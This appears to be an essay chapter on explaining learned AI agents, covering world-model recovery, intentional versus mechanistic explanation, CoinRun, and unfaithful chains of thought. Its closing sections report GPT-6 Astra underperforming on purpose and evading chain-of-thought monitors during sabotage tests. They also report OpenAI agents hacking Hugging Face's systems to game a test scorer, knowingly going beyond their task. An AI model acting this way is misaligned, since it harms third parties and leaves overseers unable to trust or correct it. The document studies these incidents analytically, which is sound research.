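AlphaZero knew the rules of chess perfectly, but that did not explain why it preferred one move to another. The same would be true of any agent covered by the theorems. An observer who recovered its world model would learn what the agent's policy implies about the environment, such as how often a lever works, but not which parts of the network produce its decisions or what would happen if an engineer changed them.

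She would not learn its goals either. Richens and colleagues compare three problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own method infers the world model from a policy and a goal. Each takes two of the three as given, but in the case that most worries safety researchers, people have only the policy and do not know for certain what the agent believes or is trying to achieve.

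Suppose that two programs in the medical example both know that inflammation comes first. One aims to refer patients who need a specialist, while the other aims to keep referrals low. On the antibiotic ward, the first refers everyone and the second refers nobody. An observer who assumed that both aimed to refer patients in need would mistake this difference in goals for a difference in knowledge, and conclude that the second program had the causal direction wrong.

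Recovered models could still be useful to people who know an agent's goal. Richens and Everitt suggest that engineers could extract causal models of systems that nobody yet understands, such as fusion plasmas, from controllers that handle them well. Hospitals might similarly check whether a program that recommends treatments represents asthma as dangerous without intensive care, which the old pneumonia model did not. Richens and colleagues also describe a version of their method that recovers the agent's own model of its environment, provided the agent acts almost optimally according to that model.

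But people need to know that an agent is competent before they can rely on a world model recovered in this way. The theorems show that an agent has a world model if it has low regret or a limited failure rate, so they can't be used to establish that the agent is reliable. To show that the assumption holds, people would have to test the agent across the relevant changes or goals, or find evidence in its internals that it will cope with those they can't test.

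## Whether a learned policy has reasons for what it does

An observer who recovers an agent's world model still doesn't know what the agent is trying to do, or whether "trying" is the right word. People ask "why did it do that?" about learned policies as readily as about one another. The question has at least three kinds of answer, and someone can get one right while knowing nothing about the others.

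### Three explanations of one button press

Suppose the CoinRun agent is on a test level with the coin in the middle. The coin is within reach, but the agent presses the button for moving right and runs past it.

A mechanistic explanation starts with the pixels on the screen. They determine the activations in the network's first layer, which determine those in the next, and so on until the last layer gives the highest probability to the button for moving right. A good mechanistic explanation would pick out the activations that mattered.

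Training explains how the network came to respond to such pictures in this way. Moving right led to the coin on every training level, so the algorithm strengthened the weights that produced this movement. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is an electrician connecting the thermostat to the boiler, which is why cooling starts the heating instead of ringing a bell. In CoinRun, the picture triggers the button press, and training built the mechanism that connects them.

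We explain an action by reasons when we cite a goal or belief that makes the action sensible. For example, the agent ran past the coin because it was trying to move right, and stopping for the coin would not have helped it do that.

These explanations are compatible, but the coin has a different role in each. It is essential to the explanation by training, because the agent learned to run right on levels where doing so led to coins, but it is not part of the agent's goal. Whether the network's response to the coin affects the button press is a separate question about the mechanism. So someone who says the agent runs right "because of the coin" may be correct about its training but wrong about its goal.

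Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people currently understand networks best through their training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Some skills have short descriptions, such as the three rules that are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody knows a comparably short set for Go. A network that recognises many kinds of object has to store facts that no general principle would supply, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording add that engineers can change a system more effectively through its learning rule, design and objective than through its finished weights.

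CoinRun supports this last point, since moving the coin in a few training levels changed what the agent learned. But it also shows that a training setup may not fully determine what an agent learns, because the original code, reward and levels were all compatible with an agent that sought the coin.

Dretske thought explaining behaviour by training sometimes also explains it by reasons. A bird that eats a foul-tasting butterfly learns to avoid others that look like it. An internal state that indicates such butterflies now controls the bird's movements, and it gained this control because of what it indicates. Dretske counted such a state as a belief. On this account, a thermostat has no beliefs, because a designer, rather than learning, gave its sensor control, but a policy that learned from reward might have some. It is harder to say what the CoinRun agent's beliefs would be about. In training,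 the way to the coin was always the way to the end of the level, so whatever internal state came to control the agent's running indicated both.

### Treating a system as a rational agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, illustrates them with a chess computer. Someone taking the physical stance would calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits. Someone taking the design stance would work through its code. Someone taking the intentional stance would treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules, and would expect it to choose one of the best few moves. "Intentional" here refers to having beliefs and desires, whether or not the system acts on purpose. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour well across many situations,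 the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

Zerilli thinks that explanations of this kind are often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified. They must be short enough for the person affected to understand, and must predict what the system will do with new inputs much better than chance. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know its reason, such as a belief that the ban would protect nearby parks, and scans of the councillors' brains would not help them. Researchers found that one image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Saying that it believes snow means wolf is likewise enough to show that its decisions are unjustified. Zerilli does not claim that the classifier literally has beliefs, only that something in it plays a similar role.

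However, an explanation can be wrong about which factor a system uses and still predict its outputs well. Zerilli considers a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in most datasets. Someone might predict its scores accurately by assuming it uses race. Zerilli admits that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable because it would draw attention to the correlation. However, an engineer who believed it would attempt the wrong repair, since the tool has no record of race to delete. Zerilli accepts that people need a deeper explanation to correct a malfunction, or when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

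Zerilli's argument also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. He points out that a parole officer's beliefs about reoffending would not predict her decisions if she had a secret connection to a prisoner. The assumption is reasonable for a classifier that only produces risk scores, but developers cannot make it about language models that act on their own. They therefore have less reason to accept the most natural explanation of a model's good behaviour.

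Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, argues that the choice between intentional and mechanistic explanation depends on the explanation's purpose, and that neither is right in every case. Defenders of intentional explanation have mainly considered AI that replaces human decision-makers, while a scientist who uses a network to explain something often benefits from knowing how the network works inside.

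### How people explain one another

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank offers to show her every calculation, but this does not tell her what she wants to know. Cappelen and Dever point out that people have always explained and justified their actions without knowing what their brains compute, so such knowledge is unnecessary for explaining an action. They are also tempted to conclude that it is irrelevant. If so, researchers will never find a network's reasons by studying its computations.

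The first conclusion is sound, but the second does not follow from it. Juries convicted people for centuries without DNA evidence, yet such evidence is relevant to who committed a crime. Knowledge of the brain also sometimes changes how people explain an action, as when doctors find that a tumour caused a sudden change in someone's character.

Cappelen and Dever also object to relying on tested behaviour alone. Suppose that engineers train a network to flash a light when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. They might treat the light as reliable evidence of a stop sign and see no need to ask what the network represents. But training shows only that the network responds to some property that most of the photographs of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. Small changes to a photograph, which a person might not see, can make the network respond differently. Engineers who call the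 network a stop sign detector have already made a claim about which property it detects.

An obvious objection to the comparison with people is that people can explain one another because they are alike. Someone who sees a man running after a bus knows what he wants because she has run after buses herself. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that AI systems differ from people in their construction, abilities and history. These systems have had no childhood, for instance, and lack human emotions and sensory experience.

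This reply is only partly right. The intentional stance works on a chess computer, which has almost nothing in common with its opponent, because everyone knows that the goal is to win. Similarity matters more when people have to guess the goal. Someone watching CoinRun's training levels would assume that the agent wanted the coin, because coins are prizes in the games people play. The agent had learned nothing from other games, so that assumption was a poor guide to what it would do.

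Language models may be a better case, because they learned from human writing. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps to predict their outputs, and that outputs generally become more predictable in this way as models improve. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that attributing beliefs can be much harder for language models than for humans or animals, because a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. A belief that explains a model's behaviour in one conversation may therefore predict its behaviour poorly in another.

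Others reject such language entirely. *AI and World Models* (2026) states that language models contain no beliefs, and that people assume otherwise because they instinctively attribute minds to anything that can converse. The warning about instinct is fair, especially for feelings, but it does not show that models lack beliefs. Whether they have beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that systems built on language models can have beliefs if these are dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, but may be too unlike humans to have them if a belief is whatever fills a certain role in the best scientific theory of human thinking. Researchers can work without settling this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies how agents represent information, report it and act on it, and uses "belief" only as a label for what it measures.

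### Whether a reason must be a cause

A consideration can make an act sensible without being the reason someone does it. In Cappelen and Dever's example, child obesity may be a good reason to tax sugary drinks, but a government might introduce the tax because many legislators own shares in companies that sell bottled water. Philosophers call the first a normative reason and the second a motivating reason.

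Donald Davidson made the best-known argument about this difference in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. Davidson concluded that the reason for which she acts must cause her to act. On this view, a goal ascribed to a policy must cause the policy's behaviour as well as fit it. "It seeks the coin" fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour on every training level, but seeking the coin was not what made the agent run to the right.

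Researchers can test whether a goal has a causal role by looking for an internal state that represents the target and checking whether changing it redirects the agent. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified 11 channels that tracked the location of the cheese, and by editing these channels they could partly control where the agent went. This is much better evidence of a goal than a list of successful runs, because the edit changed the apparent location of the target and the agent used its existing skills to head there. They also found that the network had several goals, which depended on the context, and represented the location of the cheese in more than one place, so it would be misleading to speak of the agent's one true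 goal.

The same test could distinguish between two accounts of the CoinRun agent. If the agent aims for the end of the level, some internal state should represent where the end is, and changing that state should send the agent elsewhere. If it just presses right unless something is in the way, it needs no such state, and "heading for the end" would describe where it usually finishes without explaining how it gets there. The test with the permeable wall favours the simpler account.

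Davidson later recognised that causation alone is not enough either. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish to be rid of the weight causes the other man to fall, but he does not let go for that reason. Similarly, an edit to a network can produce the expected move by accident, by disrupting other computations. Researchers can guard against this by starting the agent in many places and checking that it finds a sensible route to the new target each time.

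Dennett's account of belief is less demanding. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that, from the intentional stance, an explicit representation may be enough for a system to have a belief but is not necessary. If describing a system as having a goal predicts its behaviour well, failing to find a state that represents the goal would therefore not refute the description. This standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict what the system will do next, but an engineer who wants to remove the goal has to find whatever is producing it.

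### Explanations that models give of themselves

Researchers can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which they could not do with the CoinRun agent. But Barez and colleagues warn that the model's reply may not match what the network computed.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit must be 5, the answer can only be 95. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1.

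The model's account would be a good justification, because the school method shows why 95 is correct, but it was wrong as a description of what the network had done. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, while training gave it a different way of doing the sum. That would explain the mismatch without assuming that the model was trying to mislead. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation through a simplified copy of the network, so their account is also approximate, though they checked parts of it by intervening on the original model.

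Even when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, rather than explaining itself afterwards, it can leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

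More training on getting the right answer made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The results may not apply to harder tasks. A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing out its reasoning, but it may have to write down the important steps of a long problem to solve it.

People also leave out causes of their choices. In a 1977 study, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. People can still explain one another fairly well because they can check a stated reason against what the person does when circumstances change, much as Chen and colleagues did by adding and removing a hint.

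### Monitoring the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

Developers monitor models' chains of thought for misbehaviour. A chain of thought can omit much of the computation and still be useful for this if it reveals enough to alert a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes avoided detection while carrying out sabotage tasks.

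OpenAI says its concerns about evasion come largely from tests like these, in which it told the model to avoid detection. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall. It saw no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the model may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

The decline does not seem confined to a few extreme tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" and says Astra was significantly harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths of output. According to passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI encouraged the model to evade monitoring in some tests and left the model's signals unaltered in others.

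Astra's improved behaviour is hard to assess because its monitorability has declined. Its chain of thought may contain fewer signs of misbehaviour partly because the model misbehaves less, but it would also contain fewer if the model left them out. OpenAI can tell these apart in tests where it already knows that the model has misbehaved. In ordinary use it often does not know, so a clean chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence of good behaviour than one from Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that do not depend on reading their reasoning.

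### What motive METR inferred

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produce them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the then-current explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test.

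In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion after six days at OpenAI. They judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept cheating. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack. Some also wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources, so the earlier explanation was partly right.

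The agents' conduct supports this conclusion independently of what they wrote about their motives. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for. They could have stopped there if answers were all they wanted, but they continued because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who knew only how the scorer worked would find much of the agents' effort pointless, but their false belief explains it. The intentional stance is most useful in cases like this.

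Chen and colleagues' results call for caution about the chains of thought, but they concern what models leave out. The agents wrote openly about doing things they recognised as unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed unconcerned about a scorer reading their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on that reasoning. An unflattering reason given in those circumstances is fairly credible. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That finding deserves less confidence because it depends on what the investigators did not find.

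Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, published a version of the report that sets out its limitations. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. These agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its motives look better than they were. Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

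They also could not run the main model, so they could not test the motive directly. In a sealed copy of the test, researchers could tell some agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the inferred motive is correct, those agents should stop trying to find out how the scorer works. If they kept trying, the explanation would need to change.

The investigation did not cover the network's internal computations or how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. Some may therefore have joined mainly because another agent asked them to, even if their chains of thought mentioned the scorer.

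The answer matters for preventing a similar attack. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Removing these targets would take away much of the agents' motive for cheating, but it would not change their willingness to continue after recognising that they had gone beyond their task. To correct that willingness, OpenAI would need to know what in the agents' training had produced it.
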